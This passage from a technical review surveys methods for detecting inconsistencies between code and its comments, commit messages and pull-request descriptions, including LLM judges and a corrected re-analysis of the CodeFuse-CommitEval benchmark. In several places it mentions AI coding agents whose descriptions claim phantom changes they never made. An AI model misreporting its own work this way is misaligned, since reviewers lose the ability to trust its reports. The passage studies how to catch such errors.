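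CCISolver has separate parts for detection and repair. The detector is a fairly small network that takes the old comment, the new code and the list of edit operations, and predicts whether the comment is outdated. After each round of training, GPT-4o wrote new examples for the next round, similar to a tenth of those the detector had got wrong. Ten rounds raised the detector's F1 from 86.6% to 89.5%.

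The repair step uses a fine-tuned model with 14 billion parameters to rewrite the comments that the detector flags. On a hand-checked set of 150 inconsistent comments, human judges accepted 65% of its rewrites, compared with 59% for C4RLLaMA and 49% for the original network's repair model. Because about a third of the rewrites were wrong, automatic repair would often replace one false comment with another. Automatic repair also assumes that the error is in the comment rather than the code.

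### Separating old code from new

Nguyen, Bui and Nguyen (2025), in *Larger Is Not Always Better*, got better scores from a much smaller model. Their system, CARL-CCI, is based on CodeT5+, a language model for code, and uses about 110 million parameters. Earlier networks read the list of operations as one long sequence in which old and new code are mixed together. CARL-CCI receives four pieces of text in a row:

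1. all the code that the edit removed
2. all the code that it added
3. the old comment
4. the full list of operations in order

The classifier again outputs a verdict on whether the comment is outdated. Separating the removed code from the added code makes it easier to detect when a comment matches the removed code better, which suggests that the comment is outdated. This is a more flexible form of the 2020 rule that looked for words shared with deleted code.

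The training also rewards the model for giving similar numerical representations to a comment and an edit that are consistent, and different ones to a pair that are not. On CCIBench, labelling and separating the edits raised F1 from 89.5% to 93.1%, and adding this objective raised it only to 93.4%. The best fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters reached 88.5%.

The table compares the four systems in just-in-time mode. The first three rows come from tests by Zhong and colleagues, who rebuilt C4RLLaMA on a newer 14-billion-parameter model. The last row comes from Nguyen and colleagues.

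| System | Precision, original data | Precision, CCIBench | Detection rate, CCIBench | F1, CCIBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network (syntax tree with added clues) | 84.1% | 90.5% | 85.4% | 87.9% |
| C4RLLaMA | 86.2% | 88.2% | 89.1% | 88.7% |
| CCISolver | 87.2% | 89.8% | 89.3% | 89.5% |
| CARL-CCI | 94.3% | 94.0% | 92.8% | 93.4% |

### C4RLLaMA on 500 real functions

Xu and colleagues tested whether scores like these hold for ordinary code. They fine-tuned C4RLLaMA with its developers' scripts and reproduced the published results on the historical data, with an average difference of 2.7%. They then ran it in post hoc mode on 500 functions, each with its current documentation, from five popular Java projects.

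C4RLLaMA flagged all 500. The researchers thought the format might be the cause, because the training data contain single parts of comments rather than whole documentation blocks. When they split the documentation into 1,159 summaries, `@param` lines and `@return` lines, C4RLLaMA flagged 1,158 of them. It had flagged 49% on the historical dataset.

To measure precision, two people labelled C4RLLaMA's output for 50 randomly chosen functions. They counted an alert as correct if C4RLLaMA changed at least one passage that was inconsistent with the code, even if the new wording was also wrong. Its precision was 0.08, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.14.

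This is about what choosing functions at random would achieve. In another part of the study, people confirmed that at least 53 of the 500 functions were inconsistent, a base rate of at least 10.6%. A checker that flags every function has a precision equal to the base rate.

C4RLLaMA's precision fell from 0.83 to 0.08 because the data changed, not because correct alerts were counted differently. Its developers had compared its predictions with the dataset's labels, while Xu and colleagues used their own measure. When Xu and colleagues applied that measure to a sample of summaries from the historical dataset, C4RLLaMA's precision was 0.83, with an interval of 0.67 to 0.92.

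*CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on different functions. The team retrained C4RLLaMA and tested it on 71 Java methods with wrong documentation that a developer later corrected, and on the 71 corrected versions. Its precision was 45% when it read the whole documentation at once and 53% when it read one line at a time, compared with 50% for random guessing. When the team added more consistent methods, so that only one in ten was inconsistent, precision fell to 12–13%, compared with 10% for guessing.

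In this test, C4RLLaMA flagged 31–41% of the inconsistent methods and 36–37% of the corrected ones. The teams may have formatted the input differently, but neither team explains why the flag rates differ between the two tests. In both tests, C4RLLaMA's alerts barely indicated whether the documentation was wrong. When it correctly flagged a method, it also flagged the corrected version more than half the time.

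DocChecker, another trained classifier, did no better. Kiecker and colleagues retrained it and got better scores than the published ones on DocChecker's own test data. But on their own set of code methods, it flagged 81% of the corrected versions as inconsistent when given the documentation as a block, and 97% when given single lines.

### Why the scores did not carry over

Xu and colleagues point out that the inconsistent pairs in the historical dataset never existed in any codebase, because the commit that introduced the new code also replaced the old comment. They attribute C4RLLaMA's failure to distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on.

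One way the artificial pairs differ from real inconsistencies is that they contain only mismatches that a developer noticed and corrected immediately. Developers missed or ignored the inconsistencies that remain in a real project, so those are likely to be less obvious.

Second, the historical method assumes that the old comment matched the old code, so it can't produce documentation that was false from the start. Real inconsistencies often seem to be of this type. Among the 91 Java inconsistencies that Xu and colleagues confirmed, 48% were features that the documentation described and the code lacked, and 32% were behaviour that differed from the description. Only 20% concerned names, types or lists of inputs, which the dataset's filters select for. These shares depend on what DocPrism could find.

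This explanation accounts for missed inconsistencies better than for false alarms. The consistent pairs in the dataset did exist in real projects, so C4RLLaMA should have classified ordinary functions as consistent. It may have failed to because every training example came from a method that somebody had just edited, while most of the 500 functions probably had not been edited recently. Or it may have learned to flag any comment that a developer might improve, which could apply to almost all documentation. Neither team tested which difference was responsible.

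Both teams used post hoc mode. The artificial pairs are more realistic for just-in-time checking, because the old comment and the new code do coexist on the programmer's computer before the commit. CCISolver and CARL-CCI may therefore perform better than C4RLLaMA did. But their creators tested them only on the historical dataset and its cleaned version, so their precision on comments that programmers actually forgot to update is unknown.

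### Consequences for change descriptions

The labelling rule doesn't work for commit messages, because developers rarely edit a message when they change the code again. Zhang and colleagues instead created false messages for their benchmark by altering true ones. These messages are also artificial, because no developer or AI agent wrote them to describe the change they are paired with. The edit history of pull-request descriptions could supply labels, since developers sometimes edit descriptions after adding commits, but they also edit descriptions that are true.

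C4RLLaMA's results show that a checker's score on artificial pairs can be a poor guide to its precision on real ones, and doesn't reliably show which of two checkers is better. Judged by the labels in the historical dataset, C4RLLaMA had a precision of 0.89, compared with 0.67 for DocPrism, which prompts a general language model without fine-tuning. On real Java functions, C4RLLaMA had 0.08 and DocPrism had 0.58. No standard discount would correct for this, because by the researchers' own measure C4RLLaMA lost nine-tenths of its precision between the two datasets, while DocPrism lost a quarter.

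Measuring a checker's precision on change descriptions requires running it on real ones and having people examine a sample of the alerts. A small sample can expose a failure like C4RLLaMA's, since 50 functions were enough to distinguish 8% precision from 83%. The flag rate can also be a warning sign, and checking it takes even less work because it requires no labels. C4RLLaMA flagged all 500 of Xu and colleagues' functions, which was enough to show that it was useless on them.

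## Commit message quality classifiers

Version history does not record which commit messages are false, so several research teams instead asked people whether messages were well written and trained classifiers on the answers. Three such classifiers date from 2022 and 2023, before language models wrote many commit messages. They measure whether a message contains the right kinds of information, not whether the information is true.

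### What counts as a good message

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Commit Message?*, looked for a standard in 46 papers and in online guides, and asked 30 experienced developers. About 93% of the developers wanted a message to summarize what changed and explain why, so the researchers called a message good if it did both.

Two raters classified 1,597 commit messages from five Java projects by whether they included what changed and why, with a kappa of 0.91. On average, 56% of a project's messages included both, 28% lacked only the why, 12% lacked only the what, and the rest lacked both. The share that included both ranged from 42% to 82% across projects.

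The labeling was lenient about whether a message explained why the change was made. A message such as "fix typo a->an" counted because the reason is obvious, and so did a message that linked to an issue or pull request.

### What the three classifiers read

Tian and colleagues' classifier is a neural network that takes only the commit message as input. Before training, the researchers replaced every link with a placeholder for its type, and every file or method name with a placeholder such as "method name". They used the diff only to find those names. Because the names were removed, the network could not be used to determine which function a message referred to or whether the commit changed that function.

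In tests on held-out messages, humans had also labeled as good 81.6% of the messages that the classifier labeled good, and the classifier identified 74.0% of all the good messages. Its accuracy was 75.9%, compared with about 56% for labeling every message good.

In *Commit Message Matters*, Li and Ahmed (2023) found that many links were a poor source of reasons. Their classifier reads the message together with the contents of the linked issues and pull requests, and they report a 12% better F1 than earlier classifiers. Li, Faragó and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimization is Better than Generation* that the earlier work had accepted links without evaluating their contents. Even with the linked text, Li and Ahmed's classifier only predicts whether a reason is present, not whether it is correct.

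Faragó, Färber and Petrov (2023), in *A Full-fledged Commit Message Quality Checker Based on Machine Learning*, automated a popular guideline by the programmer Chris Beams. Their checker works in five steps:

1. It checks the formatting, for example that the first line has at most 50 characters and no full stop at the end.
2. It checks that the first line is in the imperative ("add", not "added").
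3. It looks for changes that affect only documentation, which need little explanation.
4. It looks for routine updates of version numbers, which also need little.
5. It rates how well the message explains what changed and why, on a scale from 1 to 4.

The fifth step is the hardest. The model, a fine-tuned version of CodeBERT, identified messages that explain too little with an F1 of 82.9%, a precision of 84.1% and a recall of 82.0%. These figures probably overstate its performance, because the team kept only messages on which the five developers who labelled the data were confident and agreed. The developers were unsure about 18% of the commits they rated.

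The fifth step uses only the message text. The third step also uses a count of the changed files by type, such as three Markdown files and one Java file, which raised its F1 from 91.8% to 95.4%. Giving the fifth step similar facts about the change did not improve its results. The team had begun to label whether each message matches its code change, but lists this as future work.

Faragó and colleagues also ran a version of the 2022 classifier on their own data, which cover 427 projects in many languages. Its F1 for inadequate messages fell from 73.9% to 61.5%. They attribute the drop to the narrow choice of projects and the lenient labels, so classifiers differ in what they count as a "good" message.

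### A good message can be false

The download commit's message meets the standard. Its first two sentences describe what changed (three attempts and a logged warning), and its third explains why (the server's errors at peak hours). The 2022 classifier would probably classify it as good. The Beams checker would flag it as written, because it is one long line ending in a full stop. If the author moved the last two sentences into a separate paragraph and deleted the full stop from the first, the message would probably pass.

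Neither classifier could flag the sentence about the warning log as false, and an author would have no reason to expect a higher score after deleting it. The message "Edit download.py" is true but would score badly.

There is a direct way to find out whether a score depends on the truth of a message: attach the same message to another diff and see whether the score moves. If *s*(*m*, *d*) is the score of message *m* with its own diff *d*, and *d′* is the diff of a different commit, the quantity to look at is

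*s*(*m*, *d*) − *s*(*m*, *d′*).

A scorer that ignores the diff always gives a commit message the same score with its real diff as with a different one. For other scorers, one can count how often the real diff gets the higher score, which would be 50% of the time by chance.

The test is unnecessary for a model that receives only the message, since the same text always gets the same score. The 2022 classifier's score might change slightly as a side effect of text preparation, which may not replace a function name with a placeholder if the name does not occur in the new diff.

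If *d′* changed a website's colours, a scorer could tell that the download message doesn't match it just by comparing words. A diff that edits the same file in a different way would be a harder test. The messages also have to be specific, because "fix a bug" is true of many diffs.

Passing the test is a minimum requirement, because a scorer could detect a completely wrong diff and still miss one false sentence in a message of three. A test for such errors would keep the diff and change a single statement in the message, as Zhang and colleagues did for their benchmark.

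### Language models that score messages with the diff in hand

More recent scorers do receive the diff. In *Evaluating Generated Commit Messages with Large Language Models*, Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-4 to rate messages from 0 to 4 on how accurately they capture the changes and how well they explain the reason for them. Six developers rated the same 400 human-written messages. The rank correlation between GPT-4's scores and the average human rating was 0.65 for accuracy and 0.78 for explaining the reason, where 1 would be a perfect match. Pairs of developers agreed with each other about as closely, and the researchers concluded that GPT-4 was close to human level.

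He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, re-analysed these ratings and came to a less favourable conclusion. The six developers' highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart on 45% of the messages for the what and 50% for the why. Combining six ratings removes much of this noise, so it is easier for a model to agree with the combined rating than for one person to agree with another. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's ratings with the median of the other five. The table gives the agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

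| Rater | What | Why |
|---|---|---|
| One developer, against the other five | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

GPT-4 came close to a developer on the "why" question but was much further off on the "what" question, which depends more on the diff. The three newer models did somewhat better than GPT-4 on "what" and worse on "why".

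Higher agreement with human ratings would not show whether these scores detect false statements. The rating for the "what" combines accuracy with completeness, so a low score can mean that a message is false or merely vague. If few of the 400 messages were false, most of the variation in the ratings reflects how informative each message is, and a scorer could agree well with people while hardly using the diff. Zeng and colleagues checked whether scores stayed stable when they repeated the prompt or reworded a message, but they did not pair a message with a different diff.

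Some newer criteria do consider whether the message is true. *CAMGen* (2026), which presents a system for writing commit messages, requires the stated reason to be "consistent with the code change". Its criterion also covers whether the reason is coherent and explains the change, so one rating still combines several properties.

### CommitSuite and its authenticity measure

Wan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CommitSuite*, separate these properties more clearly. Their benchmark contains 63,533 commits, and they use part of it to compare programs that write commit messages. The usual method is to count the words that a generated message shares with the developer's own, which penalizes a good message for different wording and rewards copying a bad one. Wan and colleagues report scores of this kind too, but they add a method that needs no reference text. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, receives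 the message, the diff and any related issues, and answers five yes-or-no questions:

- Rationality: does the message contain a why?
- Comprehensiveness: does it contain a what and cover all the affected files?
- Non-redundancy: is it free of repetition and useless content?
- Authenticity: is it free of modifications that are absent from the code change?
- Logicality: is it reasonable and logical?

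Only authenticity directly tests whether a message is true, and it covers over-claims. A correct judge would answer no to the authenticity question for the download message because of the warning log. Comprehensiveness tests for omissions, but mainly at the level of whole files, so the message could pass without mentioning the new time limit. The rationality question does not distinguish a false purpose from a true one, and logicality would catch a false purpose only if it sounded implausible.

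To validate the judge, three developers agreed on answers for 300 generated messages. DeepSeek-V3's kappa with those answers was 0.849 over all five questions, slightly above the average of 0.817 between pairs of developers. Agreement on authenticity alone was lower. Wan and colleagues report a precision of 95.9%, a detection rate of 92.4% and an accuracy of 90.3% for it, apparently counting "authentic" as the positive answer. These figures imply the following counts:

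| | Developers: invented changes | Developers: authentic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3: invented changes | 39 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-V3: authentic | 10 | 232 |

The judge detected 39 of the 49 over-claims (80%), and 39 of its 58 alerts were correct (67%). The kappa for this question works out to about 0.67. Many of the 49 were probably easy to detect, because the sample included output from older generators that often produced messages unrelated to the code.

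The judge's scores on larger samples raise further doubts. The table shows the share of messages that passed three of the questions. FIRA and KADEL are specialized neural networks for writing commit messages.

| Writer | Rationality | Comprehensiveness | Authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 34% | 48% | 50% |
| FIRA | 1% | 28% | 69% |
| KADEL | 2% | 9% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97% | 100% | 100% |

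KADEL tended to generate generic messages such as "Update" followed by a file name. It scored 76% on authenticity, presumably because messages that contain almost no information are seldom false, but only 9% on comprehensiveness.

The result for developers is harder to believe, because it implies that half of their messages describe changes they never made. Developers also scored 48–50% on comprehensiveness, non-redundancy and logicality, so the judge may have failed the same terse messages on nearly everything. The 300 validation messages all came from generators, so they don't measure how well the judge handles human writing. Until someone checks a sample of the rejected messages by hand, the authenticity score is weak evidence that language models write more truthful messages than people do.

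### Screening out empty messages

Quality classifiers can find commit messages that contain almost no information. Tian and colleagues examined 65 messages with neither a description of the change nor a reason for it, and found single words such as "Polish", vague remarks such as "minor changes in test", and jokes. When Faragó and colleagues ran their checker on 5,000 random messages from GitHub, it rated 55% as poor because of missing context, compared with 3% of messages from the Linux kernel.

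An optimized version of one of their models can screen a message in about 0.02 seconds on a laptop processor. At that rate, it could go through 932,000 descriptions, the number of agents' code proposals that Banik cites, in a little over five hours. It would need testing on pull-request texts first, since it was trained on commit messages.

Commit message quality classifiers are less useful when an AI writes the message. The six language models that Wan and colleagues tested gave a reason for the change in 92–97% of their messages, by DeepSeek-V3's count. Zeng and colleagues told their models to write poor messages for a fifth of the commits, because most machine-written messages scored 3 or 4 for describing what changed and the sample would otherwise have contained too few poor ones. A classifier that checks whether a message says what changed and why would pass nearly all such messages,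 whether or not they were true.

Some agents leave placeholder text in pull request descriptions. A quality classifier could flag it, although a rule about length and stock phrases might work just as well. It would be a mistake to skip further checks when the quality score is high, because a fluent description that gives a reason for a phantom change would be among the first to be exempted.

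## Language models as judges of commit messages against diffs

A more direct way to check a commit message is to give a language model the message and the diff and ask whether they agree. This requires no trained classifier, and one question covers every kind of statement in the message. The largest test of this method that this report describes is CodeFuse-CommitEval, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues published in November 2025. The researchers appear to have swapped two of their measures, so the results need correcting before anyone uses them, and the correction reverses one of their main conclusions.

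### Turning true messages into false ones

Zhang and colleagues started with 50,000 randomly chosen commits from Apache software projects. They used the original messages as consistent examples. To create inconsistent ones, they had Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, rewrite each message using whichever of seven rules suited it. For example, a message that names no file can't be given a wrong file name. When several rules were suitable, Claude chose the one it had used least.

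The table shows how the rules apply to an invented message: "Add retries and a shorter time limit to `fetch()` in download.py to cope with server errors".

| Rule | Possible alteration | Messages generated | Messages kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function name | `save()` for `fetch()` | 1,103 | 381 |
| File path | upload.py for download.py | 668 | 189 |
| Component | Puts the retries in the login system | 11,717 | 5,242 |
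| Operation | "Remove" for "Add" | 12,560 | 6,856 |
| Purpose | "to save memory" | 8,061 | 2,983 |
| Missing feature | Leaves out the shorter time limit | 461 | 176 |
| Added feature | Inserts "and log each failure" | 15,379 | 4,140 |

The last column is smaller because some altered messages were still true, and some originals had never been accurate. Zhang and colleagues used Claude again to filter both groups:

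1. Claude wrote its own message for each commit from the diff alone.
2. It compared this message with the original. If the two differed in meaning, the researchers dropped the original.
3. They kept an altered message only if Claude's own message matched the original and differed from the altered one.

This left 32,160 consistent pairs and 19,967 inconsistent ones, so 38% of the final dataset is inconsistent. The researchers then checked 100 altered messages of each type by hand and agreed that 694 of the 700 were inconsistent. Four of the six exceptions were messages with an altered operation, since "add code" and "update code" can describe the same change. The researchers did not check the consistent pairs by hand.

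### The six models and the prompt

Zhang and colleagues tested six open models from 2024 and 2025. In the basic prompt, they instructed the model to consider whether the described changes took place, whether the named files and functions were among those modified, whether the scope was right, whether the message left out anything important, and whether it contained anything false or misleading. The model returned a verdict of consistent or inconsistent, an explanation, and a list of any problems.

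Each model judged each commit five times, and the researchers used the majority verdict. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to 0, so the five answers were probably identical in most cases and the vote would have changed little.

### Two swapped measures

Zhang and colleagues define recall as the share of inconsistent commits that a model flags, which is the detection rate, and specificity as the share of consistent commits that it passes. For gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, they report a recall of 89.14%, a specificity of 79.92% and an accuracy of 85.61%. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, so it follows from the other two figures and the sizes of the two groups:

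(0.8914 × 19,967 + 0.7992 × 32,160) / 52,127 = 83.5%

This is two points below the reported accuracy. Suppose instead that 89.14% is the share of consistent commits that the model passed, and 79.92% the share of inconsistent commits that it flagged:

(0.8914 × 32,160 + 0.7992 × 19,967) / 52,127 = 85.6%

The same exchange reproduces the reported accuracy of all six models to within about 0.01 percentage points. Accuracy under the paper's definitions differs most from the reported figure for Llama-3.1-8B (47.4% compared with 62.8%).

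A second table in the paper confirms the swap. It gives the share of inconsistent commits that each model flagged for each of the seven rules. For gpt-oss-20B, the average of these shares, weighted by the number of commits of each type, is 79.92%, the same figure the paper reports as the model's specificity.

The reported precision is affected too. gpt-oss-20B correctly flagged 0.7992 × 19,967 = 15,958 inconsistent commits. It passed 89.14% of the consistent ones and wrongly flagged the other 3,493. Its precision is therefore

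15,958 / (15,958 + 3,493) = 82.0%,

and not the 87.73% in the paper, which is the share of its "consistent" verdicts that were correct. The models gave their verdicts by filling in a field called "consistent" with true or false, so perhaps the evaluation script counted "true" as a detection.

The six language models tested by Zhang and colleagues flagged 64% of the inconsistent commits, on average, and passed 86% of the consistent ones. Zhang and colleagues swap these figures, reporting an average recall of 86% and an average specificity of 64%, and so conclude that models detect inconsistent commits more reliably than consistent ones. Another count in the paper fits the corrected reading, since 1,272 of the 1,507 commits that all six models misjudged were inconsistent.

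### The corrected results

| Model | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 79.9% | 10.9% | 82.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 73.1% | 10.5% | 81.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 85.1% | 17.3% | 75.3% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 59.8% | 15.4% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 62.9% | 18.3% | 68.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 11.9% | 53.6% |

Accuracy does not depend on which class counts as positive, so gpt-oss-20B is still the most accurate model, as the paper reports. When inconsistent commits are the positive class, Kimi-K2 is no longer the most precise. It found more inconsistent commits than any other model but raised about 60% more false alarms than gpt-oss-20B.

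The correction changes the assessment of Llama-3.1-8B the most. The model called 84% of all commits consistent and missed nearly four in five of the false messages, whereas Zhang and colleagues say it calls too many commits inconsistent.

All these precisions would be much lower at a realistic base rate.

### Adding examples, reasoning steps or context

Zhang and colleagues also tried three changes to the set-up. The first, few-shot prompting, added one consistent commit and one inconsistent commit to the prompt as worked examples. The second, chain-of-thought prompting, told the model to reason through the message and the diff in steps before deciding. The third added 20 lines of unchanged code on each side of every edit, since the basic prompt included only the changed lines.

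The swap affects these results as well. The table gives the corrected detection rate followed by the false-alarm rate.

| Model | Basic prompt | Few-shot | Chain of thought | 20 lines of context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 80% / 11% | 75% / 6% | 78% / 9% | 78% / 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 73% / 11% | 67% / 7% | 74% / 11% | 70% / 9% |
| Kimi-K2 | 85% / 17% | 78% / 9% | 92% / 22% | 83% / 15% |
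| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 60% / 15% | 53% / 10% | 51% / 9% | 45% / 10% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63% / 18% | 58% / 14% | 57% / 16% | 59% / 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22% / 12% | 36% / 19% | 70% / 46% | 28% / 19% |

Few-shot prompting made every model except Llama less likely to flag a commit message as inconsistent. For gpt-oss-20B, it cut false alarms by about 40%, lowered detection by five points, and raised precision to 87.8%, the highest of any combination in the table. It also shortened most models' answers, which makes them cheaper. These results favor few-shot prompting for someone who wants few false alarms, although Zhang and colleagues recommend it as a way to find more inconsistencies.

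The choice of examples may explain the leniency. In the inconsistent example, the message describes a new sorting algorithm, but the diff only makes a string comparison case-insensitive. A model that takes this as the standard for an inconsistency could let smaller errors pass. This happened with a commit to Apache Weex, a framework for mobile apps. According to the message, the commit added a parent to `renderObject`, but the code added it to `domObject`. Kimi-K2 caught the mistake with the basic prompt, but all six models missed it when given the two examples, treating the two names as terms for much the same thing.

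Chain of thought had no consistent effect. It made Kimi-K2 flag more consistent and inconsistent commits alike, which lowered its precision to 71.9%, whereas the paper reports that precision rose to 94.3%. It also tripled the length of Kimi-K2's answers. Llama's results with chain of thought were close to useless because it flagged nearly half of the consistent commits.

Extra context lowered both the detection rate and the false alarm rate for the same five models that few-shot prompting made more lenient. Zhang and colleagues think the additional lines distract smaller models. Mistral's detection rate fell most on invented additions, from 45% to 22%, perhaps because a longer excerpt is more likely to contain something that resembles the invented change. For the two most accurate models, gpt-oss-20B and Kimi-K2, the fall in false alarms slightly outweighed the fall in detections.

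### Which errors the models missed

The per-type detection rates need no correction. These are for the basic prompt:

| Type of error | Kimi-K2 | gpt-oss-20B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added feature | 94% | 96% | 84% | 17% |
| Component | 92% | 88% | 77% | 23% |
| File path | 91% | 90% | 79% | 32% |
| Missing feature | 85% | 81% | 73% | 26% |
| Function name | 82% | 83% | 66% | 18% |
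| Operation | 82% | 75% | 74% | 26% |
| Purpose | 67% | 52% | 50% | 16% |

The best models found nearly all the invented additions, which is encouraging for checks on AI agents because phantom changes were the most common error in Gong and colleagues' collection. A judge like gpt-oss-20B would probably flag the sentence about the warning log in the download commit.

False purposes were the hardest type of inconsistency for all four models to detect. No version of the prompt helped with the Apache Doris commit, whose message falsely gave better monitoring as its aim. Chain of thought raised Kimi-K2's overall detection rate for false purposes to 82%, but it also increased false alarms.

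It is more surprising that gpt-oss-20B missed a quarter of the altered operations, since the diff alone is enough to check them. Some of these alterations may have been as hard to judge as a change from "update" to "add". Altered operations make up a third of the inconsistent pairs, so they lower the overall detection rate.

The results for omissions rest on only 176 commits. In each, the message leaves out something that the original author had considered worth mentioning, so none has an omission like the new time limit in the download commit. If an original message has an omission of that kind and Claude's own message left out the same thing, the benchmark counts the pair as consistent.

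### Why real commits are probably harder

The filtering made both halves of the benchmark easier. It kept a true message only if the message matched what Claude had written from the diff alone, which removed 36% of the originals. Some of these were inaccurate, but others presumably contained true information that is not in the diff, such as the remark about the file server at peak hours. A judge is especially likely to flag a statement it cannot confirm, so false-alarm rates on unfiltered messages would probably be higher than the 10–18% in the corrected results.

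An altered message stayed in the benchmark only if Claude could tell it apart from the original. This removed 60% of the altered messages, many of them because the original had already failed. It also excluded any error Claude overlooked, and other models would probably find such errors hard too. The hand check can't show how many errors were excluded this way, because the researchers drew their 700 messages from those that remained.

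The commits are also small, with an average message of 85 characters and an average diff of 36 lines in 2.6 files. Pull requests by coding agents can be far larger, with descriptions of several paragraphs, and a judge would have to find one false sentence among many true ones.

Claude wrote every false message and people wrote the true ones, so a judge might tell them apart by style. The phrase "enhance bytes_appended accuracy for improved monitoring" in the altered Apache Doris message sounds more like a language model than a hurried developer. Having Claude reword the true messages too would have removed this clue. Descriptions by AI agents would also avoid this bias, because the same writer produces both the true and the false statements. Gong and colleagues note that very few studies of inconsistency have looked at agents' descriptions.

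The table may slightly overstate the models' false-alarm rates. All six models objected to 235 of the consistent commits, and Claude may have missed real errors in some of those messages. Even if all 235 are wrong, the difference is less than one percentage point.

### Pull requests compared with issues

Developers often end a pull-request description with a phrase such as "Fixes #2617", where the number refers to an issue. This phrase is a short change description, because the developer is claiming that the code does what the issue asks. Işık, Çağlar and Tüzün tested whether language models can detect when the code does something else in *Enhancing Pull Request Reviews* (FORGE conference, 2025).

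They took a sample of 194 pull requests with linked issues from Transformers, a Python library for machine-learning models. Project maintainers had merged 163 of these and closed the other 31 without merging. The researchers read each pair and gave it one of four labels:

| Label | Meaning | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | The code does what the issue asks and nothing unrelated | 132 | 68% |
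| Missing | The code leaves out part of what the issue asks | 32 | 16% |
| Tangling | The code includes unrelated changes | 26 | 13% |
| Missing and tangling | Both | 4 | 2% |

75% of the merged pull requests were exact, compared with 29% of the unmerged ones, so maintainers had accepted 40 that did too little or too much. If the author wrote "Fixes", a "missing" label means that this was an over-claim. A "tangling" label is less informative about the description, because an author who makes unrelated changes may well mention them.

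Four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two sizes of Llama 3.1) then assigned the labels. They did best when the prompt contained the issue text, the pull request text and the diff. The larger Llama model had the highest weighted F1 (the average of each label's F1, weighted by how common the label is) at 0.62, and GPT-4o scored 0.59. Always answering "exact" would score 0.55.

A follow-up paper, *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Classify Pull Request-Issue Alignments* (Altunhan, Kamalı and Tüzün, 2026), reports that the best of the four models labelled 64% of the pairs correctly, while always answering "exact" would get 68%. Among the pairs with a problem, the best prompted model gave 47% a label other than "exact".

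Fine-tuning brought little improvement. Altunhan and colleagues labelled another 206 pairs, trained six models on half of the enlarged collection and tested them on the other half. The most accurate model scored 66%, again below the roughly 68% achieved by always giving the same answer, even though the researchers chose each model's best training round by its score on the test data. GPT-4o, fine-tuned in the same study, scored 56%.

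Disagreement over the labels partly explains the weak results. Two experienced programmers labelled the additional pairs independently, and their kappa was only 0.575, compared with 0.892 for Gong and colleagues' labels on pull-request descriptions. Developers can reasonably disagree about whether a small clean-up is part of a fix, and no model can match the labels much more closely than people agree on them.

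### Newer and closed models

All the models so far date from 2025 or earlier, and CodeFuse-CommitEval includes no closed ones. Tests that isolate this skill have become rare. In *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices*, Khan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that only one of the 31 code-review datasets they counted from the era of large language models tested understanding of a change as a separate task, compared with 16 of 60 earlier datasets. Researchers now tend to test it as part of larger tasks, such as writing review comments.

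Two studies from 2026 tested recent models on issues and pull requests. Both arose from concern about benchmarks for coding agents, which use an issue as the task and the code of the linked pull request as the reference solution. If the issue and the code do not match, the benchmark is unfair to the agent.

Wang, Xu and He (2026), in *PAIChecker*, read all 500 tasks in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified and found that 68 (13.6%) were mismatched. The most common reason was that the pull request was incomplete or introduced a new bug. Some other categories, such as issues whose details emerged only in later discussion, do not involve a false description.

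Wang and colleagues' checker, PAIChecker, works in three phases. Three specialized agents first compare the issue with the text around the pull request, each looking for different problems. A coordinator then combines their findings and drops any label that the evidence does not support. Finally, the system checks the result against the code. On the SWE-Gym dataset, it correctly decided whether an issue and its pull request were mismatched in up to 92% of cases. Wang and colleagues tested it with GPT-5.3 Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, and it beat the best alternative method by 5 to 12 points with each model.

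An accuracy of 92% is less impressive when mismatches are uncommon. On SWE-bench Verified, a checker that approved everything would be right 86% of the time. The order of PAIChecker's phases is also a drawback for auditing descriptions, because the first two rely on the author's text as a summary of the code. A convincing false description could mislead both, and only the last phase could correct the error.

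Wang and colleagues also give an example of a single prompt going wrong. In the data-versioning tool DVC, somebody had accidentally linked a pull request to the wrong issue. Given everything in one prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced an explanation that correctly described the two as "entirely unrelated", but then labeled the pull request as doing more than the issue asks. A count of verdicts would include this as a detected mismatch, but a developer who saw only the label would look for the wrong problem.

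Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar (2026) avoided the problem with overall accuracy by reporting the rare cases separately in *Merged, but Did It Fix the Issue?* A model received an issue with all its linked pull requests and had to pick the one that fixed it, or answer "no fix". The researchers labelled 1,051 issues from 699 projects by hand. In the test set, 476 issues had a merged fix, and 60 had merged pull requests, none of which fixed the issue.

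| Model | Overall accuracy | Merged fixes found | "No fix" recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.2% | 93.1% | 88.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.7% | 94.1% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 92.7% | 95.4% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.6% | 95.6% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.1% | 96.0% | 53.3% |

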